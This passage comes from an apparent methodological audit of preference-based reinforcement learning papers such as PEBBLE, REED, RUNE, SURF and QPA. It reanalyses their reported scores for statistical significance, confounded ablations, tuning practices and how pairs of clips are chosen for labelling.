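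Metcalf and colleagues state that each bracket in their results is a standard deviation over ten random seeds. On Cheetah-run with 1,000 labels from the perfect labeller, PEBBLE scores 0.87 (0.18) and distillation REED scores 0.93 (0.20). The gap is 0.06, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18^2 + 0.20^2}{10}} = 0.085$$

REED's advantage is only 0.7 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.24. Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.49, so two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

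The average of the two variances is 0.0362, so the number of runs needed to detect a true gap of this size with 80% power is

$$n \approx 15.7 \times \frac{0.0362}{0.06^2} \approx 158$$

per method. This figure is sensitive to rounding. The printed scores have two decimals, so the gap before rounding could be anything from 0.05 to 0.07, and the requirement anything from 116 to 227 runs. In any case it is more than ten times what the experiment had.

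On Walker-walk with 50 labels, by contrast, PEBBLE scores 0.21 (0.10) and distillation REED scores 0.66 (0.24). The gap of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.082, so it is 5.5 standard errors, with a p-value well below 0.001 and a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.63. By the formula, three runs per method would have been enough. The formula somewhat underestimates the number of runs needed for gaps this large, but ten runs leave plenty of margin. Even if the gap were only 0.27, REED's score would be more than double PEBBLE's.

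### All of REED's main comparisons

Two examples can't show which kind of gap is typical, but the same calculation works for every task and budget in REED's full results with the perfect labeller. The table below gives REED's lead over PEBBLE in standard errors, using the contrastive variant because the distillation variant collapses on the robot-arm tasks. With ten runs per method, a lead has to exceed about 2.1 standard errors to pass a test at the 5% level, or slightly more when the two methods' spreads are very unequal.

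| Task | Numbers of labels | REED's lead in standard errors, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 | 5.4, 5.9, 3.9, 2.0, 0.7 |
| Cheetah-run | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 | 3.7, 2.4, 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 | 5.0, 3.3, 5.4, 5.7, 3.1, 3.9 |
| Button Press | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 | 1.2, 0.7, −0.1, −0.6 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 | 1.2, 3.1, 2.3, −0.3 |

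Thirteen of REED's 24 leads over PEBBLE are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. A Bonferroni correction for 24 tests leaves about seven, all on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. So REED has a real advantage in these experiments, but mostly on locomotion tasks with few labels. It has no clear advantage on Button Press at any label budget.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly normally distributed. If both methods used the same seeds, a test that pairs runs by seed might detect smaller gaps, but it would require the individual scores.

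Some of the printed numbers are also doubtful. For Quadruped-walk with 50 labels, the main table lists 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.31 for contrastive REED. The appendix instead lists the 0.83 for contrastive REED, with the same standard deviation of 0.12, and this matches the abstract. The calculation above uses the appendix's figure. With the main table's figure, the lead of 5.0 standard errors becomes a deficit of 0.7. The main table's overall averages match its own entries, so if the appendix is right, contrastive REED's average there should be 0.69 instead of 0.64.

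There are other signs of copying errors. On Walker-walk with 1,000 labels, the two REED variants have identical averages and standard deviations for all six simulated labellers. The same is true on Quadruped-walk with 250 labels. Two different algorithms would hardly ever agree on all twelve numbers. Confirming and correcting any errors would require the original run data, because they can't be fixed by recalculating from the tables.

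### Matching a score is harder to show than beating it

REED's best-known claim is that 50 labels do the work of 500. This is a claim that two scores are equal, and a small or insignificant gap is weak evidence for it. Comparing the better REED variant with 50 labels against PEBBLE with 500 gives these 95% confidence intervals for REED's score minus PEBBLE's:

- Walker-walk: −0.28 to +0.12
- Quadruped-walk, using the distillation variant: −0.09 to +0.27
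- Cheetah-run: −0.37 to +0.05

All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with equality, but also with REED falling well short on Cheetah-run. An equivalence test would be more suitable because it checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. If a difference of up to 0.10 counts as negligible, this test would need nearly 80 runs per method on Walker-walk for 80% power, even if the true scores were identical.

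Two methods can also differ clearly when their bands overlap on a plot. On Walker-walk with 200 labels, PEBBLE scores 0.52 (standard deviation 0.17) and contrastive REED scores 0.84 (0.20). Their one-standard-deviation bands overlap from 0.64 to 0.69, but the gap between the scores is 3.9 standard errors, which makes it one of REED's clearest gains.

Claims that a method "matches with a tenth of the labels" therefore need more runs than claims that it "does better with the same labels", but papers usually support both with the same few runs. The large gains at 50 labels make it likely that REED saves some labels, but the factor of ten is much less certain because it depends on where two noisy curves reach the same height.

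### Gains that may come down to one run

Liang and colleagues report success rates at the end of training for seven robot-arm tasks with two label budgets each, which makes 14 comparisons. They add RUNE to PEBBLE on six of the tasks and to the PPO version of the 2017 method on the seventh. The success rate is higher with RUNE in 12 comparisons and the same in two. None of the 12 differences exceeds 1.7 standard errors, so no single comparison would pass a standard two-sided test.

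On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE's success rate over five runs is 0.8 ± 0.4 and RUNE's is 1 ± 0. If five numbers between 0 and 1 average 0.8, their standard deviation is largest when four are 1 and one is 0, which gives $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. PEBBLE therefore seems to have solved the task in four runs and failed in one. This assumes that the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by the number of runs, but dividing by one less implies nearly the same pattern. If the two methods were equally reliable and one of the ten runs failed, that run was as likely to be one of RUNE's as one of PEBBLE's.

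The figures for Door Close with 500 labels are the same, 0.8 ± 0.4 against 1 ± 0. On Door Unlock, RUNE has a success rate of 0.8 ± 0.4 at both budgets, so it probably had a failed run there too.

PEBBLE's figure on Drawer Open with 10,000 labels, 0.98 ± 0.08, can't be the mean and standard deviation over five runs that its caption describes. Five success rates that average 0.98 fall short of 1 by a total of 0.1. Even if one run accounts for the whole shortfall, the standard deviation is less than 0.05. Either the figure is a misprint or the spread covers something other than five final scores, such as repeated evaluations of each agent.

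RUNE's record of twelve wins and no losses is better evidence than any one of its gains. If RUNE made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of twelve wins out of twelve would be 1 in 4,096. But Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates for the exploration bonus and reported the best results. If all three settings were as good as plain PEBBLE, the best of them would still beat it three times out of four. The chance of twelve wins would then be about 1 in 32, assuming the team picked the best rate separately for each comparison. RUNE probably helped on some of these tasks, but five runs are too few to tell which ones or by how much.

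SURF involves a similar choice. Park and colleagues set the confidence threshold for its extra labels at 0.999 for three tasks and 0.99 for the others. They found that performance on Walker-walk changed little between these values, so the choice may not have mattered much.

### One baseline with several scores

PEBBLE is the baseline in most of these papers, but its scores often differ between papers even when the task and the number of labels are the same. The table compares the results of Liang and colleagues, who measure success at the end of training, with those of Metcalf and colleagues, who average over all of training. The second and third rows use the PPO version of the 2017 method.

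| Baseline | Task and labels | Success at the end of training | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Sweep Into, 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.28 ± 0.12 |
| PPO version | Button Press, 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| PPO version | Button Press, 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |

The choice of measure could account for most of these differences. For example, an agent that fails for the first 65% of training and then succeeds 80% of the time has a final score of 0.8 but an average of 0.28 over training. In the last row, the standard deviation is also ten times larger for final scores than for averages, so detecting a given gap would take about a hundred times as many runs with final scores. But averaging also shrinks the gap, which offsets much of this advantage. On Sweep Into, RUNE's lead over PEBBLE is 0.2 at the end of training and only 0.01 in the average.

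The PEBBLE baselines also differ in their settings. The original PEBBLE experiments mostly chose pairs of clips for which the reward model's prediction was closest to even, while the SURF, RUNE and REED papers chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. For the robot-arm tasks, Liang and colleagues trained the policy on batches of 512 steps and showed the labeller clips of 50 steps, while Metcalf and colleagues list batches of 1,024 steps and clips of 25. Any of these differences could change PEBBLE's score.

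Published results for the 2017 method also conflict. Lee and colleagues gave its PPO version 1,400 or 2,100 labels on three locomotion tasks and found that it could not match PPO trained on the true reward. In the REED experiments, the same kind of baseline has a normalised return of 1.0 on Walker-walk with only 1,000 labels.

A likely reason is the reference agent. PPO learns slowly, and Metcalf and colleagues stopped training on this task after 500,000 steps. A PPO agent trained on the true reward may still have been performing poorly by then, which would make it easy to match. Lee and colleagues instead compared against the level PPO eventually reached. A normalised return of 1.0 therefore means little unless the paper also reports how well the reference agent performed.

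### Re-runs by other groups

Some of these problems disappear when one group runs several methods with the same code and the same measure. Metcalf and colleagues did this with ten runs per method, using the settings from the original papers. Some tasks show large differences in opposite directions, which are lost in the averages over tasks. On Walker-walk with 50 labels, SURF scores 0.47 (0.13) and PEBBLE 0.21 (0.10), so SURF leads by 5.0 standard errors. On Cheetah-run with 500 labels, SURF scores 0.56 (0.16) and PEBBLE 0.86 (0.14), so SURF trails by 4.5 standard errors.

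The Cheetah-run result is odd because SURF scored 0.55 there with 50 labels, so ten times as many labels made almost no difference. The cause may be a problem with the re-run's settings rather than SURF harming learning on this task.

RUNE's average equals PEBBLE's because a large lead on Quadruped-walk with 500 labels (1.10 against 0.56) offsets lower scores elsewhere. RUNE trails PEBBLE by 3.6 standard errors on Cheetah-run with 500 labels, and it also trails on Button Press, a robot-arm task of the kind it was designed for. The Quadruped-walk figure is somewhat suspect, since both REED variants and Meta-Reward-Net have exactly the same score and standard deviation as RUNE there (1.10 and 0.21).

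When Metcalf and colleagues averaged over four kinds of simulated labeller, including two that give wrong answers, the differences between the older methods became small. PEBBLE averaged 0.53, SURF 0.54, Meta-Reward-Net 0.50 and RUNE 0.46, while contrastive REED averaged 0.68. These averages have no error bars, but nothing in them suggests that the three older additions to PEBBLE improve on it in general.

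Muslimani and colleagues re-ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE with 14 runs each, on five locomotion and balancing tasks made harder by adding random numbers to what the agent observes. On Cheetah-run, for example, only 17 of the agent's 171 inputs were relevant. The team judged that PEBBLE "performed comparably" to SURF and RUNE, and used this as a reason to continue with PEBBLE alone.

This is further evidence that the gains of SURF and RUNE do not carry over easily to other settings, but it does not refute the original results. The added noise changes the problem, and the experiments used 400 to 10,000 labels, whereas SURF's clearest gains came with very few. Muslimani and colleagues' significance tests also compared each method with and without R2N, not the three methods with one another.

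In those tests, R2N improved the final return in all 15 combinations of task and method, with p-values of 0.006 or less, and nearly half of the improvements were 50% or more. The tests were one-tailed, but doubling the p-values to make them two-tailed would still leave all 15 below 0.05. This is the strongest statistical evidence from any paper in the audit. It doesn't show that R2N improves feedback efficiency in general, because without the added noise R2N performed about as well as the methods it extends.

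All of these re-runs came from groups presenting their own methods, so a large replication by researchers with no method in the comparison would be stronger evidence.

### A large effect with three runs

PBRR's results come from the fewest runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on four simulated problems in which optimising the hand-written reward leads to bad behaviour: setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling self-driving cars on a highway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In the traffic task, the flawed reward favours a high average speed, so the cars learn to block the on-ramp and keep other vehicles off the highway. PBRR uses preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy to learn a correction to the hand-written reward.

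With three runs per method, a shaded band of one standard error contains the true average only about 58% of the time if results follow a bell curve. A 95% confidence interval is more than four times as wide. The gap between two methods' averages has to be at least 2.3 standard deviations to pass Welch's test at the 5% level.

In every environment except traffic control, PBRR beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of preference collection. After the first round, no baseline outperformed it in any environment. With three runs, an observed gap must be very large to reach significance, but the low statistical power also means that it probably overstates the true effect. Requiring significance in only one round is also lenient, because each round adds another chance of a false positive.

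The reported advantage is plausible because it appears on very different tasks and the baselines include methods that start from the same flawed reward, but its size is uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them with different seeds. The repaired rewards worked reliably for the new policies, so the rewards' success did not depend on the policy originally trained alongside them. In the insulin task, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse.

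## Which part of each method produced the gain

A gain can be far larger than the variation between runs and still have a different cause from the one given in its paper. PEBBLE is the most important case because so many later methods build on it. It differed from its baseline, Preference PPO (the PPO version of the 2017 method), in three ways at once.

### PEBBLE's three changes

The first change is unsupervised pre-training. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and a comparison between two clips of random movement teaches the reward model little. PEBBLE's agent therefore explores for 10,000 steps before anyone labels anything. During this phase its reward for reaching a state $s$ is

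$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the agent has already visited. The reward is high where few earlier states lie nearby, so the agent learns to produce varied behaviour, which gives the labeller more to compare.

PEBBLE also replaces PPO with SAC. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from what the current policy has just done and then discards that experience. SAC, which is off-policy, stores every step and learns from it many times, so it usually needs much less experience. In PbRL, however, each stored step carries the score the reward model gave it at the time, and these scores go out of date whenever new labels change the model. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms for this reason. PEBBLE instead recalculates every stored score after each update of the reward model, which is called relabelling.

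The last change is in how the methods choose which pairs of clips to show the labeller. Preference PPO selects pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ, while PEBBLE selects pairs with high entropy, $-P\log P-(1-P)\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip. The entropy is 0.69 when $P$ is 0.5 and 0.33 when $P$ is 0.9, so PEBBLE chooses the pairs for which $P$ is closest to 0.5.

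### What the ablation isolates

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of relabelling and pre-training with an ablation, which removes or adds one component at a time. They used a single task, Quadruped-walk, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per version. Relabelling improved performance substantially. Adding pre-training made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final return. They also compared ways of choosing queries, on more tasks, and found that the choice made little difference on the easier ones.

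Every version in this ablation used SAC, so the experiment can't show how much of PEBBLE's lead came from replacing PPO. Relabelling corrects outdated scores in the old experience that SAC reuses. PPO keeps no old experience, so it doesn't have this problem. The gain from relabelling is therefore measured against SAC with outdated scores rather than against the PPO baseline.

Lee and colleagues found that adding pre-training also improved Preference PPO on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. Part of PEBBLE's lead over plain Preference PPO therefore came from a component that both methods can use. Lee and colleagues argue that PEBBLE is better able to benefit because SAC can keep learning from the exploratory experience after pre-training ends.

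### The matched comparison in B-Pref

A team that included PEBBLE's lead authors ran a fairer comparison for the B-Pref benchmark. The team gave both methods unsupervised pre-training, chose queries for both by disagreement between reward models, and tuned each method separately for each task. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, and its lead was especially large on the robot-arm tasks.

The main remaining difference was that PEBBLE used SAC with relabelling, while the method it was compared with used PPO. Both fitted the same type of reward model with the same loss, so the comparison is evidence for a better underlying RL algorithm, not for a better way of turning labels into rewards. The two implementations also came from different public code bases, their policy networks differed in size, and pre-training lasted 10,000 steps for PEBBLE and 32,000 for the PPO version.

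A simple calculation can separate the two kinds of progress. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ be the return of an agent trained on the true reward, $J_{\text{pref}}$ the return of an agent trained on preferences with the same algorithm, and $N = J_{\text{pref}}/J_{\text{true}}$ the normalised return. Then

$$\frac{J_{\text{pref}}^{\text{new}}}{J_{\text{pref}}^{\text{old}}} = \frac{J_{\text{true}}^{\text{new}}}{J_{\text{true}}^{\text{old}}} \times \frac{N^{\text{new}}}{N^{\text{old}}}$$

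The first factor on the right is the new algorithm's advantage without any preferences. The second is the change in the share of performance the agent keeps when it learns from comparisons. Suppose PPO earns 600 and SAC earns 900 when trained on the true reward, while their preference-trained versions earn 480 and 810. The new method's return is 69% higher, but SAC accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the better use of preferences for only 1.125.

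B-Pref reports its robot-arm results as plain success rates, so they can't be split this way without the reference agents' scores. The original PEBBLE experiments give some evidence that the second factor is also above 1. PEBBLE matched its reference agent on the locomotion tasks, while Preference PPO fell short of its own reference agent even with more labels. But those experiments gave the two methods different queries, and the main baseline had no pre-training.

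A better RL algorithm could also plausibly make labels more useful. Lee and colleagues argue that an algorithm which needs a lot of experience will also need a lot of feedback. On Walker-walk, PEBBLE collects its 1,400 labels in ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart. An agent that learned slowly on that schedule might use up its labels before it could walk, so the labeller would have compared only clips of it falling over. It is hard to say how much of PEBBLE's lead this explains. Spacing the sessions further apart would give a slow learner more time, and would require more simulated steps but no more labels.

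The source of the gain is easier to identify in later methods that build on PEBBLE. Park and colleagues used the same PEBBLE settings for SURF and the PEBBLE baseline, and chose queries by disagreement for both. Any real difference between the two must therefore come from what SURF adds or from how those additions were tuned.

### Code details that outweighed the algorithm

Comparing SAC with PPO is complicated because each name refers to a large program with many settings. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined PPO's claimed advantage over its predecessor, TRPO. Both algorithms are designed to keep each new policy close to the last one. TRPO uses an explicit constraint, while PPO clips its objective so that large changes bring no extra benefit. Researchers generally attributed PPO's better results to the clipping.

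The standard PPO program contained nine other changes that its paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such changes, training at least 80 agents for each average.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
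| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison (the first and last rows) is between PPO with the extras and TRPO without them, and PPO wins on all three simulated robots. On Hopper it leads by 470 points, but by only 99 when neither algorithm has the extras and 47 when both do. On Humanoid, TRPO with the extras beats PPO by a wide margin.

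Engstrom and colleagues' results show that the extras explain most of the lead that people had attributed to clipping. Their conclusion that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the extras are equal goes a little too far. With extras, the 95% confidence intervals of PPO and TRPO don't overlap on Walker2d or on Humanoid, though each algorithm wins one of the two tasks. TRPO also had a tuning advantage, because the team searched for its best combination of extras but used the standard one for PPO.

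Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, extended this kind of test to more than 50 design choices. They implemented all of these in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying related choices together because the best value of one setting often depends on another. Some details that papers rarely mention had large effects. Starting with smaller weights in the last layer of the policy network raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the value function, the network's estimate of future reward, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d.

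The algorithm mattered as well. PPO's objective did better than the alternatives on four of the five robots, and on the two hardest it still did better when each objective used its own best settings. TRPO was not among the alternatives, so this result doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues. However, Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that comparing algorithms from different code bases makes it impossible to tell whether the algorithm or its implementation caused an improvement. The PEBBLE and B-Pref comparisons both have this weakness.

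Such details could matter even more in PbRL. PPO needed reward scaling, among other extras, for its best results, and in PbRL the scale of the reward can change each time the reward model learns from new labels. This is a guess, because none of these studies trained agents on learned rewards.

### An older algorithm that caught up

On the Atari 100k benchmark, tuning an older method removed a newer one's lead. In 2019, SimPLe learned a model of each game and let the agent practise inside it. It did much better than Rainbow, an established algorithm that learns from stored experience.

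Rainbow's usual settings were meant for 50 million steps of play, while the benchmark allows 100,000. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) reports three changes to those settings: the agent updated its network at every step instead of every fourth, started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and looked 20 steps ahead instead of 3 when estimating returns. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 steps, was about 25% better at 100,000, and scored higher on 17 of the 26 games. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) describes the changes as minor adjustments. The retuned agent is Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), which later held up well when Agarwal and colleagues ran it 100 times.

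Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, made a similar attempt with eight network updates per step, and his version of Rainbow split the games evenly with SimPLe. It finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kielak's version also beat SimPLe's own Rainbow baseline on all 26 games, even though that baseline had been tuned for learning from little data. Knowing that researchers tuned a baseline is therefore of little use unless they also report how thoroughly they tuned it.

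Kielak attributes the newer methods' gains to the extra updates. His experiment doesn't fully isolate their effect, because he also changed how quickly the agent stopped exploring and how often it refreshed part of its network. Still, both retuned agents show that SimPLe's lead didn't require a learned model of the game.

PEBBLE's lead has held up better against a tuned baseline than SimPLe's did. B-Pref gave the older method new components and settings tuned for each task, and that method still performed worse than PEBBLE on most tasks. But no one independent of PEBBLE did the tuning, and SimPLe's lead also seemed to hold up against a tuned baseline at first.

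### Settings chosen with a reward that users don't have

Tuning is a further problem, because researchers usually try several settings and keep the one that earns the highest true return. Real users of PbRL can't select settings this way because they have no true reward. If they had one, they could train on it directly.

PEBBLE's settings vary between tasks. SAC's learning rate is 0.0005 for the walker, 0.001 for the cheetah and 0.0001 for the quadruped. With a budget of 1,400 queries, the labeller answers 140 per session for the walker and cheetah but 70 for the quadruped. Someone with a new robot would have to find such values without a score to guide the search.

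*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) is one of the few papers to measure how much the rule for choosing settings matters. It introduces Ada-Pref, which lets the link between reward differences and choice probabilities vary from pair to pair, and compares it with the standard loss on three simulated robots, using ten runs each. The paper used two rules to choose settings. One picked the settings whose policy had the highest true return. The other picked the settings whose reward model had the highest preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks as the labeller did. A real user could measure preference accuracy.

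| Task | Standard loss, chosen by true return | Standard loss, chosen by accuracy | Ada-Pref, chosen by true return | Ada-Pref, chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,621 | 2,875 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 2,751 | 3,177 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 745 | 1,692 | 1,135 |

Under the realistic rule, return on Hopper fell by 44% for the standard loss and 33% for Ada-Pref, even though the reward models the rule selected were slightly more accurate than the others. On the other two robots, return fell by less than 6%.

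Ada-Pref stayed ahead under both rules, and its relative lead was larger under the realistic one. So tuning on the true reward can overstate how well a method would work for a user without overstating its advantage over a rival. But the results table has no error bars, and three tasks are too few to show that this is typical. The realistic rule also isn't fully realistic here, because the table lists each selected policy's highest return during training, which can't be found without the true reward.

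Imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy demonstrations, has the same problem. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 agents and simulated practitioners who each picked the best of 25 settings. Comparing the states the agent visited with those in the demonstrations often led to settings that worked well. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, however, every algorithm did much worse than when settings were chosen by the true reward. Selecting by the learned reward also worked poorly. This is discouraging for PbRL, where the learned reward is an obvious substitute for the true one and there are usually no demonstrations to compare with.

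A user could instead judge each setting by asking people, but then tuning needs labels too. A hypothetical team that tries 20 settings, trains ten agents with each and collects 1,400 labels per run would use $20 \times 10 \times 1{,}400 = 280{,}000$ labels, 200 times the number that a paper would report. At five seconds per label, that is about 390 hours of work. The team could train only one agent per setting, which would take 28,000 labels, but runs vary so much that it might well choose the wrong setting.

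For its PPO baseline on robot arms, B-Pref considered four intervals between labelling sessions and five session sizes, which gives 20 combinations, a reasonable number to try. Running each once with 20,000 labels would use 400,000 labels in total. A program supplied the labels, so papers have no reason to count the ones used for tuning when they compare methods on equal terms. But leaving them out matters when a paper presents its label count as the human effort that a task requires. Settings that work on many tasks without changes would solve much of this problem, because users could tune once for all later tasks or skip tuning altogether.

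### When the source of a saving matters

A user choosing between PEBBLE and Preference PPO to train a simulated robot benefits from needing fewer labels, whether the saving comes from SAC, from the queries or from pre-training, which requires only computing time. This is a good reason to take PEBBLE's gains seriously even if they come mostly from reinforcement learning.

Knowing the source of a gain helps predict where it will reappear. An advantage that comes from SAC won't help a developer who trains a language model with PPO, or with DPO, which has no reinforcement learning step. It may also disappear once both methods can use a new RL algorithm. If researchers credit such a gain to better use of preferences, they may look for further gains in the wrong part of the method.

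Relabelling is the strongest candidate for an advance in PbRL itself, because it is only needed when the reward changes during training. SAC already existed, but relabelling made it practical to use with a changing reward. On the one task where Lee and colleagues tested SAC without relabelling, it performed much worse.

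## Choosing which comparisons to label, tested against random choice

To save labels, PEBBLE and most later methods use active selection, which means choosing the pairs to label by some measure of how informative they are. Choosing pairs at random takes almost no computation and has turned out to be a strong baseline, even though many random pairs can teach the reward model little, for example because it already ranks the two clips correctly or because the clips are equally good.

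### Why selection ought to help

A simplified case shows how many labels well-chosen comparisons could save. Suppose a labeller wants a robot to walk at one particular speed out of 1,024 possible speeds, and always prefers the clip whose speed is closer to that target. Each label shows whether the target is above or below the midpoint of the two clips' speeds. If the program always picks a pair whose midpoint halves the remaining candidates, ten labels are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the midpoints fall at random, $n$ labels narrow the target down to about $2/n$ of the range on average, so finding the right speed takes roughly 2,000 labels.

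Real reward models have thousands of unknown parameters, labellers make mistakes, and the program has no list of the candidates that remain. Ideally, it would choose the pair whose label would improve the agent most. Lee and colleagues point out that this is intractable because it requires averaging over everything the agent might do after learning from the label. Researchers instead estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each pair.

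Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. If a fraction $p$ of the models favours the first clip, the variance of their votes is $p(1-p)$. It is zero when all the models agree and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly.

PEBBLE's entropy rule looks only at how close the predicted probability is to 0.5. Information gain, one of the rules compared by Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, combines the two ideas:

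$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is model $i$'s probability that the first clip is preferred, $\bar P$ is the average of $P_i$ over all $M$ models, and $H$ is the entropy that PEBBLE uses. The gain is large only when the individual models make confident but conflicting predictions.

The rules can choose different pairs. In this example, four reward models score two candidates:

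| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first clip is preferred, by model | 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Disagreement, $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.19 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Information gain | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Entropy favours pair X, while disagreement and information gain favour pair Y. The clips in pair X may be equally good, in which case a label would teach the models almost nothing. On pair Y at least one model is badly wrong, and the label will help show which. But if all the models share a mistake, none of these rules will detect it.

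### Mixed results on games and simulated robots

The earliest evidence comes from Christiano and colleagues, who found that choosing comparisons by disagreement performed worse than random choice on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation. Their tests used 700 simulated labels and five runs on the robotics tasks, and 5,500 labels and three runs on most Atari games. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went back to random choice for nine Atari games. They report that disagreement had worked no better and had slowed the reward model's training. They give no figures, so readers can't check this.

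PEBBLE's results were more favourable. In ten runs per rule on Quadruped-walk, disagreement and entropy both beat random choice, though neither helped on the easier Walker and Cheetah tasks. B-Pref, also using ten runs, confirmed the advantage on Quadruped. It also tested coverage, which ignores uncertainty and picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

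In B-Pref's tests with the simulated labeller that calls close pairs a tie, the uncertainty rules received fewer clear answers than the other rules but still produced higher returns. Each answer therefore seems to have been more useful, which supports the theory behind active selection. However, both positive results come from one robot and from overlapping teams.

### Pairs that no longer matter to the agent

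Hu and colleagues proposed an explanation for the weak results. Methods such as PEBBLE choose pairs from a store of past behaviour, and the pairs that look most informative often show things the agent no longer does. Labels on those pairs may improve the reward model overall without helping the agent improve its current behaviour.

They first tested this on a small task in which an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal, with only eight labels in total. Choosing clips at random and choosing them by disagreement both often led to clips from places the current policy rarely visited. Choosing clips from recent behaviour led to much better performance.

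They then measured how likely the current policy was to produce the clips PEBBLE selected on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, and found that the likelihood was low. When they changed only the selection rule, so that pairs came from recent behaviour, both the likelihood and the returns rose. This experiment leaves out QPA's other two changes, to the agent's stored experience and to the labelled clips.

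For most tasks, QPA draws pairs at random from the latest 10 trajectories (records of complete episodes), while the PEBBLE baseline uses disagreement to choose from the latest 100. QPA also needs only one reward model. Its results show that random choice from recent behaviour can beat disagreement over a longer history, not that a better measure of information helps. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from all stored trajectories instead, performance fell.

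They also give a mathematical argument. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy produces, $\alpha$ the error that the RL algorithm adds when it estimates future reward, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Then

$$\text{average error in estimated future reward} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With their discount factor of 0.99, the first term is $100\epsilon$, so small reward errors on current behaviour can matter a lot. Errors on other behaviour don't appear in the bound, but the bound only covers how well the agent evaluates what it already does. To improve, the agent must also judge actions it rarely takes, so ignoring other behaviour could be harmful. Hu and colleagues found that shrinking the pool to five trajectories did not always help, and suggest that the clips were then too similar to one another.

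Outdated pairs can explain only part of why active selection disappoints, since they don't account for the earliest failures. Hu and colleagues note that on-policy methods avoid the problem because they naturally select from current behaviour. Yet Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, and choosing comparisons by disagreement still worsened results on some tasks.

The size of QPA's advantage is less certain than its record of wins suggests. The table below uses the averages and standard deviations that Hu and colleagues reported for the full method, based on five runs each and the label budgets from their main experiments.

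| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | QPA's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 (163) | 803 (133) | 4.4 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 (147) | 468 (153) | 2.5 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 (162) | 653 (109) | 1.5 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 (124) | 467 (32) | 1.4 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 (114) | 496 (139) | 1.1 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 (301) | 670 (302) | 0.9 |

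Only QPA's two Walker results pass a test at the 5% level, which requires a lead of more than about 2.3 standard errors. The calculation is approximate because the printed spreads also include variation between repeated evaluations. Uncertainty rules gave PEBBLE no benefit on Walker, but they did help on Quadruped-walk, where QPA's lead is smallest in standard errors. Choosing comparisons from recent behaviour may therefore help on different tasks than choosing them by uncertainty.

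### An offline test with conflicting conclusions

Offline methods never collect new behaviour, so all the pairs come from one fixed dataset. Shin and colleagues compared disagreement and information gain with random choice in this setting. They estimated uncertainty either from an ensemble of seven reward models or by dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to vary its predictions. On the mazes they started with five random pairs and added one per round. A score of 100 matches the performance of training on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

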